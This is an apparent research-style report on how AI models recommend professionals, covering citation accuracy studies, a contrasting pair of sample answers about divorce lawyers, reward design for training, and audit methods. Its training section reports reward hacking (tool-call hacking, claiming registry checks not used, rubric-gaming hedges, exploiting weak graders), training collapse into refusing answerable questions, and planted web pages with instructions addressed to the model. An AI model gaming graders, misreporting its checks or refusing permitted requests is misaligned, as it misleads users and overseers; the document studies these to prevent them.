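An assistant that recommends three dentists may have looked up 40, removed two with suspended licenses and picked three of the rest at random, or it may have invented all three. The user can't tell which from the names alone, so the assistant has to say how it got them, briefly enough that a user in pain will read it.

### Five kinds of uncertainty

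A person deciding whether to call a lawyer may be unsure of several things, and each needs different evidence.

| What the user may not know | What can settle it | What an answer can often state |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lawyer exists | An official record that matches the name and place | "The State Bar lists her at this address" |
| Whether the license is current | The same record, on the day of the check | "Active on December 3" |
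| Whether the lawyer is good | Usually nothing that anyone publishes | "I found no reliable measure" |
| Whether the lawyer suits this case | Certifications, the lawyer's own description, then a conversation | "Her website mentions dividing a business" |
| How the assistant made the list | The system's record of its searches and selection | "I drew three names at random from 14" |

Phrases such as "highly recommended" and "verified" don't make clear whether the assistant checked a professional's credentials or the quality of their work. A user who reads "verified" next to a lawyer's name may take it as praise of her skill when the assistant checked only her license.

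### Naming the source instead of giving a score

Ibrahim and Zaki propose that assistants tell users what kind of source a name came from instead of giving a confidence score. For a nursing home, the assistant would say whether it had verified the home against Medicare's Care Compare or produced the name from training data. Where a model answering from memory usually invents the names, as with doctors, they propose that it decline.

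A confidence score would be more convenient if it worked, since one number could cover every source. It would have to be *calibrated*, meaning that names given 80% confidence turn out to be real about 80% of the time. A common measure of the failure is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, and then computes

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

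A calibration error of 0 is perfect, but it doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores are useful. If 60% of a model's names are real and it gives every name a 60% chance of being real, its calibration error is 0, yet the scores can't be used to tell the real names from the invented ones.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested four models without search in May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Each model was shown what a user had liked, recommended ten more items and rated its confidence in them from 0 to 100. The items were films, toys sold on Amazon and local businesses on Yelp. Depending on the model and the type of item, between 39% and 99% of recommendations appeared in the catalog, while average confidence stayed between 67 and 86. Confidence was too low for films, nearly all of which existed, and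 far too high for toys, about half of which weren't in the catalog.

Discarding the recommendations with the lowest confidence scores hardly helped. At best, this lowered the share of items missing from the catalog by 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of 48 tests it made the remaining list slightly worse. Ravikumar thinks the scores reflected how well an item suited the user's taste, not whether it existed. Referring to the catalog in the prompt made the Yelp recommendations more accurate for both models he tried it on, but Llama's confidence scores rose while Claude's fell. A real business can be missing from Yelp's data, and newer models' confidence scores may be more reliable. Still, developers should not show users a model's own confidence score unless they have tested that score on providers in the same field.

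The source class avoids this problem because it describes what the system did, which a developer can record. But information about one lawyer may come from several sources, such as the state bar for her license, her website for her fees and reviews for her reputation. A single label on her name would make the website's claims seem as reliable as the state bar's records, so the assistant should attach the source to each claim instead.

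### Why citations are not enough

Many assistants already link to sources, and Ibrahim and Zaki suggest working out the source class from those links. That would take little work, but a link next to a claim is weak evidence that the linked page supports the claim.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with search on 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities, including ones on law, medicine and personal finance. A model judged 761,495 of their citations against the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of them, the answer seriously misrepresented the page or made a claim that wasn't there. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 misrepresented the source in 42.3% of its citations and chose an unsuitable one in 8.0%.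 For Claude Haiku, the figures were 12.3% and 30.1%.

Longer reports have the same problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that links from the major developers' models worked at least 94% of the time, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The study's software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, which may have made the models look worse. The share of supported claims also fell as the models searched more. It went from 79% at 2 tool uses to 17% at 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A referral that takes five to seven searches is near the low end of that range, where more claims were supported.

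The true source of a claim may also be a page the assistant never cites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied chats donated by 613 people and ran further tests on current models. For 30% to 46% of claims, the attached citation supported the claim. Other cited pages supported some of the rest, and pages the assistant had read but not cited often supported more. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the assistant had retrieved. Only 1% to 2% of links were invented, so a user who checks only that a link works will learn very little about whether the claim is supported.

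Ordinary software should therefore write the "checked" line, using the result of the registry lookup. If the lookup didn't run or found two people with the same name, the line shouldn't appear, however confident the model's prose is.

### What people do with notices

People rarely check sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot in March 2024 and checked a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. Citations raised their trust even when the researchers had picked the links at random, although relevant links raised it more. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), a small study of 12 students, click rates stayed below 25% on all nine assistants tested. People choosing a surgeon may be more careful than people asking why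 leaves change color, but an assistant shouldn't rely on that. It should state the result of a check in the answer itself and offer the link so the user can repeat the check.

Warnings about AI can lower people's trust in it without helping them use it well. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the standard line, "AI can make mistakes", or a series of cards explaining specific risks with examples. Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI (3.85 against 3.97, a difference that could be chance). Everyone saw some warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard line has any effect. In *The Transparency Trap*,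 Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people and found that some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the answer more.

Detailed uncertainty scores can discourage people from checking an AI's answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Some participants saw uncertainty scores for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word, and others saw none. None of the scores made people's final answers more accurate. People who saw scores for each step clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they felt the reasoning had already been checked. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no scores).

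None of these experiments tested a source-class notice, so its effect on whom people call is unknown. Ding and colleagues' result with random links is a reason for caution, since "checked against the State Bar" might make users trust a lawyer's skill as well as her license. But unlike a standard disclaimer, a notice can give users information they lack.

Suppose half of the doctors an assistant names come from memory and half from search. At the match rates Ibrahim and Zaki measured for gpt-5.6-terra, about 11% of the names from memory and 64% of those from search would match a doctor in the right city, or about 37% overall. A user who sees only "AI can make mistakes" under every answer has to rely on the 37% average, but one who is told whether a name came from memory or search can use the rate for that source. Users can't easily guess the source themselves, because assistants differ so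 much in how often they search. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 questions to GPT-5.3, which searched for 14% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched for 83%.

### Two answers to one request

Suppose a user writes, "Who is the best divorce lawyer in Sacramento? We have two kids and my husband owns a construction company." The lawyers below are invented. A poor answer might read:

> Here are the top divorce lawyers in Sacramento:
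>
> 1. Ottilie Marrack is widely regarded as the city's leading divorce attorney, with a 98% success rate.
> 2. Joaquin Brellford is an award-winning advocate known for protecting parents' rights.
> 3. Priscilla Tanworth has 4.9 stars and extensive experience with complex, high-asset cases.
>
> Any of them would be an excellent choice for your situation. AI can make mistakes, so please verify important information.

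A better one, from an assistant that has done the checks, might read:

> I can't tell you who is best, because I found no reliable measure of how well divorce lawyers do. These three are qualified to handle a divorce that involves children and a business:
>
> 1. Ottilie Marrack, 916-555-0134. Her website gives a rate of $450 an hour.
> 2. Joaquin Brellford, 916-555-0172. His website says he also works as a mediator.
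> 3. Priscilla Tanworth, 916-555-0119. Her website says she speaks Spanish.
>
> I checked all three on the State Bar of California's website on December 3, 2026. It listed them as active and as certified specialists in family law, and their pages there showed no public discipline. The phone numbers come from those pages.
>
> I couldn't check how well they handle cases like yours or whether they are taking clients. I have only their own word that they have experience with businesses. I'd ask each one whether they have ever worked for your husband or his company, because that could prevent them from representing you.
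>
> I started with the State Bar's certified family law specialists in Sacramento County, found fourteen whose websites mention dividing a business, and drew three of those at random. Payment didn't affect the choice. The list leaves out good lawyers who don't have the certification.
>
> You can repeat the license check by entering each name in the attorney search on the State Bar's website. If you tell me your budget, or whether you and your husband agree about the children, I can narrow the list.

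In the poor answer, the assistant accepts the word "best" and supports it with claims nobody could verify. Divorces rarely have a clear winner, so a 98% success rate means nothing. In the better answer, the assistant says it can't rank the lawyers and then gives the user what information it can. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says that a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and try to follow the rest.

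The better answer also claims only what its evidence supports. The user can confirm "Listed as active on December 3" in a minute, and the date matters because a license can lapse. The answer identifies the lawyers' own websites as the source for their experience with businesses. The poor answer's "Extensive experience with complex, high-asset cases" may come from the same kind of page, but it reads like an independent judgment.

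The poor answer ends with a request to verify "important information" but doesn't specify which information or where to verify it. The better answer identifies gaps specific enough for the user to act on, and the question about the husband's company could save her from paying for a consultation with a lawyer who has to turn her down.

If the assistant doesn't explain how it chose the names, a user may assume that the first lawyer listed is the best and that unlisted lawyers are worse. The system should write this explanation from its records too, because a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its choice.

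All this makes the better answer more than three times as long. A developer could put the selection method behind a link, but the list of what was and wasn't checked should stay beside the names, because few people open links.

### Follow-up questions

When a user asks whether a particular firm is any good, a plain yes would suggest knowledge the assistant rarely has. The assistant should run the same checks on the firm as on its own suggestions and report the results separately. It might say, "The firm is licensed, and I found no public discipline. Clients praise how quickly it returns calls, but I found nothing reliable about its results. What do you need it for?" The last question matters because a firm that is a good choice for a simple uncontested divorce can be a poor one for a fight over a company.

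When a user says "just pick one," the assistant should pick one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, false answers and refusals to general questions. People preferred even the false answers to the refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied only when refusals were rare. Refusing some questions also didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate, so a developer can't count on refusals to make its assistant seem careful.

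Their result doesn't justify inventing a name, but here the assistant has three qualified lawyers and the user only wants to stop deliberating. It can choose based on anything the user has mentioned and say, "Call Brellford first, since you hope to avoid court and he also works as a mediator. I can't separate the three on quality." If nothing distinguishes them, it should pick at random and say so, because a made-up reason would mislead the user about how much it knows. If it hasn't confirmed that any of the three exist, it should do that before picking.

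### When the provider has a disciplinary record

Suppose the user replies that a friend has recommended Corwin Haldstrom, another invented lawyer, and the State Bar's website shows that he was once suspended. "Haldstrom has a history of stealing from clients" would be both unfair and legally risky. An accurate report might read:

> The State Bar's page for Corwin Haldstrom shows a 30-day suspension in March 2019 for failing to return fees he hadn't earned. When I checked on December 3, 2026, it listed him as active and showed no later discipline. If you are considering him, I suggest reading the decision on that page and asking how he handles advance payments.

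Confirming the lawyer's identity matters even more before a negative report like this one. If the assistant can't tell which of two lawyers with the same name the record belongs to, it should send the user to the register without describing either lawyer's record, since even saying "someone with this name was suspended" could lead an innocent lawyer to lose a client.

An assistant's description of a disciplinary decision should stay close to the official wording. It should not call a failure to return fees theft, or call a suspension a permanent loss of license. Many US states protect fair and accurate reports of official proceedings from defamation claims, which is another reason not to embellish. It is unclear how courts will apply that protection to AI.

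The assistant should word an accusation differently from a finding. If the case were still open, it could write, "The State Bar has charged Haldstrom with failing to return a client's fees. The State Bar Court had not decided the case as of December 3." If he had appealed or the court had cleared him, the assistant should say so in the same sentence as the charge, because some users won't read past that sentence.

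The date and current status of an old event help the user judge how much it matters. Ibrahim and Zaki stress that the SEC's disclosures record past events and are not judgments about current conduct. They also cite research showing that these disclosures predict future misconduct by individual financial advisers. An assistant should therefore report a serious finding even if it is old, without presenting it as proof of what the person is like now. If the user asks directly about discipline, the assistant should report everything the register shows, even a trivial old fine that it would leave out of an ordinary recommendation.

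The assistant should also be careful with its wording when it finds nothing against a provider. It can say "The State Bar's page shows no public discipline", but not "he has a clean record", because that would also cover private warnings, undecided complaints and other states' records, which it hasn't seen. If the user wants an alternative to Haldstrom, the assistant should check the other lawyers in the same way before comparing them. Otherwise Haldstrom may look worse only because he is the one it investigated.

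## Training a model to recommend this way

A developer can build the registry lookups, the random draw and the "checked" line in ordinary software. Other parts, such as noticing that three pages praising a provider all come from one press release, depend on the model. Training can improve those parts, but no published work appears to train a model on the whole task of recommending providers.

Researchers have published methods for training models to decline when an answer is likely to be wrong, use search, satisfy a written checklist and vary their answers. Most of their experiments used open models much weaker than the assistants people used in late 2026, and many tested those models on trivia. Combining these methods for referrals is a proposal, and nobody has tested the reward described below.

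### The steps

1. Write the policy. OpenAI uses its Model Spec as a target for training, and illustrates it with short prompts near a decision boundary, usually with one compliant and one violating response. The two answers about Sacramento divorce lawyers could serve as such a pair. A written policy isn't enough by itself. OpenAI says its models lag behind the Spec partly because training can't cover every situation, and because a model can give the right output in training for the wrong reason.

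2. Show the model example conversations. These should include the whole procedure, with failed lookups and dropped names as well as the final answer. The providers should be invented, so that the model learns how to check a dentist instead of memorizing particular dentists.

3. Let the model practice with search and registry tools. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The practice could take place in a simulated city with 40 invented dentists, a licensing register and a few hundred web pages. The developer then knows the truth about every dentist and doesn't have to pay for live searches.

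4. Grade the answers. The choice of what earns points is the hardest part, because the model will learn whatever the grader actually rewards.

5. Test on held-out cases. The test should use cities, professions, wordings and kinds of promotion that never appeared in training, and a different grader.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model graded this way should always guess, because a guess might earn a point and admitting ignorance can't. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know."

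At gpt-5.6-terra's match rate from memory, naming a doctor would score about 0.11 points on average under ordinary grading, and declining would score 0. Training on those scores would make the model name more doctors, although most of the names would be wrong. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores higher than admitting that.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a model that searches, comparing an open model with a version that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers. On 80 difficult questions, accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 19% to 4%. The share of wrong answers therefore rose from 40% to about 45%, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

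### The naming threshold

To discourage guessing, the grader has to penalize false names. Suppose a correct name is worth *b*, a false name costs *c*, and a useful answer without names is worth *a*. If a name has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth

pb − (1 − p)c

on average. The model should give the name only if this exceeds *a*:

pb − (1 − p)c > a

p(b + c) > a + c

p > (a + c) / (b + c).

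With b = 1, c = 4 and a = 0.3, the threshold is 4.3/5, or 0.86. "Right" means that the provider exists, is licensed and practices the correct specialty in the correct place, regardless of quality.

The published formulas usually leave out *a*, the value of a response that gives no names. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. The threshold is then λ/(1 + λ), or 0.80 when λ is 4. The threshold for referrals is higher because an assistant that gives no names can still explain how to use a register or which questions to ask. If that help is worth as much as a correct name, the threshold reaches 1 and the assistant should never name anyone it isn't certain about.

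The right values depend on the request. Those below are only illustrations, with *b* fixed at 1.

| Request | Cost of a false name (*c*) | Value of an answer without names (*a*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Plumber, not urgent | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Primary care doctor | 4 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Immigration lawyer, needed tomorrow | 9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Cancer surgeon | 20 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

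With search, Gpt-5.6-terra's match rate for doctors was 64%, and the true figure is probably below 86% even allowing for real doctors who didn't match. Given these values, an assistant that has searched but not checked the register shouldn't name a typical doctor it finds.

The calculation is different for additional names. Once a list has one good name, the alternative to adding another is a shorter list, so *a* drops out of the calculation. But a second name also adds less than the first. If it adds 0.3, the model should include it only if the probability that it is right is at least 4/4.3, or 0.93.

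### Training a model to abstain

If these values are used as the reward so that the model learns when to decline, it can learn to decline even questions it could answer correctly. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for errors. On 500 questions that the model could still answer correctly at least 94% of the time, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to less than 0.01 within ten training steps.

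The hard questions caused the collapse. Answering them lost points on average, so training made the model more likely to refuse, even on the easy questions. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A common safeguard, which penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior, didn't prevent the collapse, because the penalty has less effect as refusal becomes nearly certain. The average reward rose from a negative number toward zero during the collapse, so a developer watching it would have thought training was working.

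Referrals could easily meet the main condition for this collapse, which is that answering every question loses points on average. If a model has a 64% chance of being right and loses 4 points for a wrong answer, naming a doctor scores an average of 0.64 − 0.36 × 4, or −0.8 points. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap," in which a model starts refusing before it can discover correct answers.

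Liu and colleagues tried a more careful bonus, giving half a point for "I don't know" only when none of the model's attempts at a question was correct. The model still learned to give up on hard questions. To prevent this, they withheld the bonus for most of early training, while the model was learning to search, and applied it fully once accuracy had stopped improving. A developer training a model to make referrals could similarly teach it to use the registry tool before rewarding it for abstaining.

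Che and colleagues recommend training the model without an option to abstain. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and software applies the threshold when a user asks a question. Training rewards correct answers and adds a score of 1 − (Y − r)², where *r* is the reported confidence and *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for correctness has to be large enough that the model can't score higher by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. With the confidence score alone, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% averages 0.76, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% averages 1.

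Two other teams got good results by keeping the decision to withhold an answer outside the answering model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained models only for accuracy and used a separate estimate of confidence to withhold doubtful answers. They compared this method with three ways of training a model to abstain, matching the answer rate of each. Their method's average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower, though it did better than the best of the three, TruthRL, in only 17 of 27 comparisons. TruthRL had outperformed a simpler filter because it gave better answers, but it was no better at choosing which ones to withhold.

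In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a second component to decide which of a fixed model's answers to release. On trivia questions, it released answers to 31% of questions instead of 20%, and the error rate fell from 23% to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning on the answering model gave no consistent gain. But on another set of questions, the new component did worse than refusing everything would have. A component tuned on recommendations of doctors in large US cities might fail in the same way on recommendations of plumbers in Leeds.

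An adjustable threshold also matters because an assistant needs a different threshold for surgeons than for restaurants. The evidence conflicts on whether training can make the threshold adjustable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the balance between accuracy and false answers. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards. If the threshold is set in software, the developer can change it without retraining.

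### A reward for referrals

A reward for referrals could combine three kinds of grading in the simulated city.

The first is a registry check. The grader looks up each name and gives 1 point if the identity, license, specialty and location are all correct, and −4 if any is wrong. It averages the points over the names, because a total would reward longer lists. An answer with two correct names and one suspended dentist scores (1 + 1 − 4)/3, or about −0.67. An answer without names gets 0.3 if it gives the user a working way to find someone. The penalty should start small and grow as the model learns to use the registry, to reduce the risk of the model refusing to name anyone.

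The second is a disclosure rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks. The answer should give the source and date of each check, identify what nobody has checked, and explain how the assistant chose the names. If any of these is missing, the answer gets no points for good names but still loses points for bad ones.

The third is planted promotion, where some of the simulated web pages contain a dentist's ranking of himself, a rewritten press release, invented reviews or instructions addressed to the model. The developer runs the same request many times with these pages and many times without them, and deducts points if the model recommends the promoted dentist more often with them. This tests which dentist the model recommends, so it can't pass just by warning the user about advertising.

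### How a model could game it

A model can easily pass the registry check by naming only famous practices, which have the most pages and the easiest names to match. Those answers would all be correct, so a stricter check wouldn't help.

A model could also cite the register without using the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this "tool-call hacking." Research agents learned to make tool calls that raised their reward without basing their reasoning on the results. A referral model might look up a dentist, overlook a suspension and still report that it had checked. The developer can detect this by changing a dentist's record in the simulated register from "active" to "suspended" and repeating the request. If the model still recommends the dentist, it isn't using the record.

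Hedging is harder to prevent, because a rubric for disclosure rewards caveats. In experiments with medical advice, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on checklists in which each criterion added points. The model's checklist score on health questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether it made an emergency referral clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It had learned to earn easy points by covering things nobody had asked about. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

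Grouping the criteria raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. The model earned points for a group only if it met every criterion in the group and avoided a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The disclosure rubric for referrals should work the same way, with one failure for claiming a check that isn't in the system's log and another for burying the names under warnings.

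A model can exploit its grader's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training under a weak and a strong grader, using three leading models as a reference panel. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly credited on medical questions, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a referral grader might accept "licensed, according to her website" when the rubric requires a check of the register.

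A strong grader can't make up for a missing criterion. In the same study, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model, which was more concise and made fewer factual errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria during training so that the model can't rely on satisfying a fixed list, but this doesn't add criteria the developer didn't think to write. So the developer should also have people who haven't seen the rubric read some of the answers and say which they would rather receive.

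### Rewards over many answers

A reward on single answers doesn't measure how concentrated recommendations are across users. In the earlier example of 40 equally qualified dentists, a model that always names the same three earns the same reward as one that picks three at random, because both give every user three good names. If one dentist's record is slightly easier to match, training will even favor the fixed list.

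A grader can reward variety only by comparing many answers to the same request. GRPO, a common training method, already generates a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. But if the developer gives every answer the same score for the group's variety, each answer's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that score.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solve this by giving each answer its own credit:

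credit = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers).

Suppose each answer names one dentist, so each dentist's target share is 1/40, or 0.025. If 16 of 64 answers name Dr. Lee, then for each of those 16, 15 of the other 63 answers (a share of 0.238) also name Dr. Lee. Each of the 16 therefore gets 2 × (0.025 − 0.238), or about −0.43. An answer naming a dentist who appears nowhere else in the group gets +0.05. Over time, the model names Dr. Lee less often.

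An invented dentist has a target share of 0, so an invented name that appears once gets a credit of 0, which is better than −0.43. The developer therefore has to keep the penalty for false names large enough to outweigh any gain from variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded both quality and differences in meaning between answers, and found that this improved both (*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*). For referrals, the comparison should use the providers' identities, since two very different answers can recommend the same dentist.

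GRPO, the usual training method, also weakens rewards for variety. An answer that differs from the rest makes the others more distinctive too, which raises their rewards and therefore the group's average. GRPO subtracts that average from each answer's reward, so the answer that differs loses part of the benefit of being different. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a bonus for differences between pairs of answers keeps only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight in a group of *K* answers. That is zero for two answers, a third for four and three-sevenths for eight.

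Their remedy credits each answer with what it adds to the group's total reward. They tested it by training a model, with two answers per question, to match the spread of people's answers to opinion questions. With GRPO, the model settled on the majority's answer and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. With the new method, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.08. A developer who added a variety bonus to standard training could therefore end up with more concentrated referrals than before.

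### Making the selection in software

A random draw in software is a simpler and more reliable way to make the final choice of names than any of these rewards. Models are poor at making random choices, even when they interpret the instructions correctly. Arabi and colleagues prompted a small model to simulate flipping a coin that should come up heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. Training reduced this to 4%, which is eight times the target. Larger models without this training did no better on a broader set of such tasks. Software can make the draw correctly every time, and the developer can record it for an auditor.

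Rewards based on many answers may still be useful when the model searches for candidates, because the draw can include only those it finds. Where no register lists all the candidates, a developer could reward the model for finding different qualified providers across repeated searches, and leave the draw to software.

### Side effects

Training a model on referrals can change its behavior elsewhere. A model that learns to decline to name surgeons may also start declining to name restaurants, or refuse when a user asks whom it would trust. The developer should therefore include many requests that the model should answer with names, in every kind of wording, and track how often it does so.

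An attempt to make recommendations fairer can create a new bias, and Gillani and Baig tentatively explain the name preferences they found this way. In the simulated city, the developer can assign names to dentists at random and reassign them between runs, so that a name never predicts quality. Rewarding the model for recommending a particular mix of names would teach it to consider names when choosing a dentist.

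Training on real providers would also leave outdated names in the model, since a dentist who was active during training may have retired by the time a user asks. Adding more real names may not make the model's memory more reliable. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training a model on new facts first reduced false answers and later increased them. The simulated register can discourage reliance on memory by listing the same dentist as licensed in one run and suspended in the next, so that the model earns points only by looking the dentist up.

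### Training compared with product design

Many of these problems have a cheaper remedy in the product around the model.

| Problem | Product fix | What training could add |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | Always search for referral requests, and drop names that fail a lookup | Declining when no tools are available |
| Lapsed licenses | Check the register each time | Very little |
| Concentration | Draw the names in software | Broader searches for candidates |
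| Planted promotion | Remove hidden text and block known attacks | Recognizing praise that isn't independent |
| Missing disclosure | Write the "checked" line from the log | Explaining clearly what remains unknown |
| Unsuitable providers | Ask every user a fixed set of questions | Asking the one question that matters most |

Always turning search on is the best first step, because a developer can do it immediately. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, that setting alone produced the large gain in match rates for doctors. But it costs more per answer, and many names still failed to match, so the registry lookup is also necessary.

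A developer could try to save money by training the model to search only when it needs to. *SAAS* (2026) does this by comparing a model's attempts with and without search, and repeats the comparison throughout training because the model's need for search changes as it improves. This makes sense for general knowledge, but a fixed rule to always search is better for referrals to licensed professionals, because a model can't learn from training whether a license is active today.

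A fix built into a product protects only the people who use that product. People can run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b without search, a register or a random draw, and outside developers can build on a proprietary model and leave its search tool off. In those settings the model's own behavior is the only protection its maker can supply. Makers should therefore train every model to at least decline to name individual doctors and other small providers from memory, and to point the user to a register instead.

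## Auditing an assistant's recommendations

Whether a developer trains the model or builds checks into software, somebody has to test what the finished assistant recommends. An outsider can do much of this by asking the assistant many questions and comparing its answers with public records. The questions are easy to ask, but a small mistake in method can leave the tester confident in a wrong result.

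### Three designs

The audits described so far include three designs. Ibrahim and Zaki matched real names to registries, Gillani and Baig randomized invented profiles, and the Bali audit, *Invisible to the Machine*, began with a census of the market.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Matching real names to registries | How often the names are real, licensed and free of discipline | Why the model chose them |
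| Randomized invented profiles | How much a rating, a fee or a doctor's name changes the choice | Whether the assistant would find such a doctor in real use |
| Full market census | Which providers the assistant never names, and how concentrated its recommendations are | What caused the pattern, or whether other markets have it |

Audits with different designs can seem to disagree when they measure different things. Ratings were the biggest factor in which invented doctor an assistant chose, but not in whether a Bali venue appeared in its recommendations, probably because a real café has to turn up in a search before the assistant can recommend it.

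A census takes the most work. Google's listings service returned at most 20 places per request, so one request for a busy street would have missed some businesses. Norly, the company behind the Bali audit, split every area that returned 20 places into four smaller ones and made 760 requests. It then compared its census with Foursquare's database and estimated that it had found only about half of all food businesses. Most of the missing businesses were places such as food stalls and hotel bars, which the assistants rarely or never named, so the true share of businesses that assistants leave out is probably higher than the audit's 85.6%.

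For licensed professions, the official register is close to a complete list of practitioners, though the auditor has to remove people who no longer see clients. Jack and colleagues used an easier substitute, a catalog of 533 brands. With a catalog, an auditor can see which of its entries the assistant never recommends, but not what share of the whole market is missing.

### The procedure

1. State the question. It should be narrow enough for a number to answer, such as "Does turning on search raise the share of recommended dentists who are registered in the right city?" The auditor should write down the main comparison, and the rules for excluding answers, before collecting any. Gillani and Baig also ran their analysis on simulated responses with known effects built in, to confirm that it would find them.

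2. Fix the places, professions, phrasings and repeats. Several phrasings are worth more than many repeats of one. For *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), Jack and the same team sent 50 shopping and business questions to four model configurations, 30 times each. Lists from identical requests had an average Jaccard index, the measure of overlap described earlier, of 0.50 to 0.61. Rewording a question without changing its meaning lowered the overlap by another 0.21 to 0.32. Someone should also read the questions before sending them. Ibrahim and Zaki's template produced "Which a hospital in Denver would you trust most?" The mistake affected every field equally, so it could not favor one, but few users write that way. Once the questions are final, the auditor can publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits it.

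3. Record the model version, date and search setting for every answer, along with the location, the type of account, the full text and the sources. The auditor should also confirm that each setting worked. Ibrahim and Zaki checked that none of their 2,010 answers with search turned off contained a citation.

4. Extract the names. A language model can do this if people label a sample by hand to measure its errors. The Bali audit's extractor found 99.1% of the venues, and 97.6% of those it listed were correct. Yet it got every venue right in only 84% of the sampled answers, because a list of several names gives it several chances to slip. Jack and colleagues used two models and counted a brand only if both found it. This kept out false names but missed some real recommendations. The extractor also has to separate providers the assistant recommends from those it merely mentions or warns against.

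5. Match the names to a registry, using one written rule for all of them. For each profession, a person should then check perhaps 100 matched and 100 unmatched names.

6. Compare the results with a base rate. If 5% of the recommended firms have a disciplinary record, that is reassuring where 10% of similar firms have one and worrying where 1% do.

7. Publish without harming named people. Ibrahim and Zaki released totals and the code for repeating the match, but left out small groups from which a reader might identify someone. They also withheld the names they had checked by hand, which protects those providers but makes the checking harder to verify. Sharing the names with another research team under a confidentiality agreement would address this. If an assistant keeps recommending a suspended doctor, the auditor should tell the developer at once instead of waiting for publication.

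### How matching errors mislead

Norly found that a Foursquare listing didn't help venues, but only after a repair to Norly's matching software. The software had failed to recognize some of the names the assistants used, and it failed more often for venues that were missing from Foursquare. This made a listing seem to help, with an odds ratio of 1.70. After the repair, the same answers gave an odds ratio of 0.84, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

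An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose assistants recommend 20 of 100 listed venues and 20 of 100 unlisted ones, so a listing makes no difference. If the software recognizes 18 of the listed venues but only 12 of the unlisted ones, the apparent odds ratio is

(18/82) / (12/88) ≈ 1.61.

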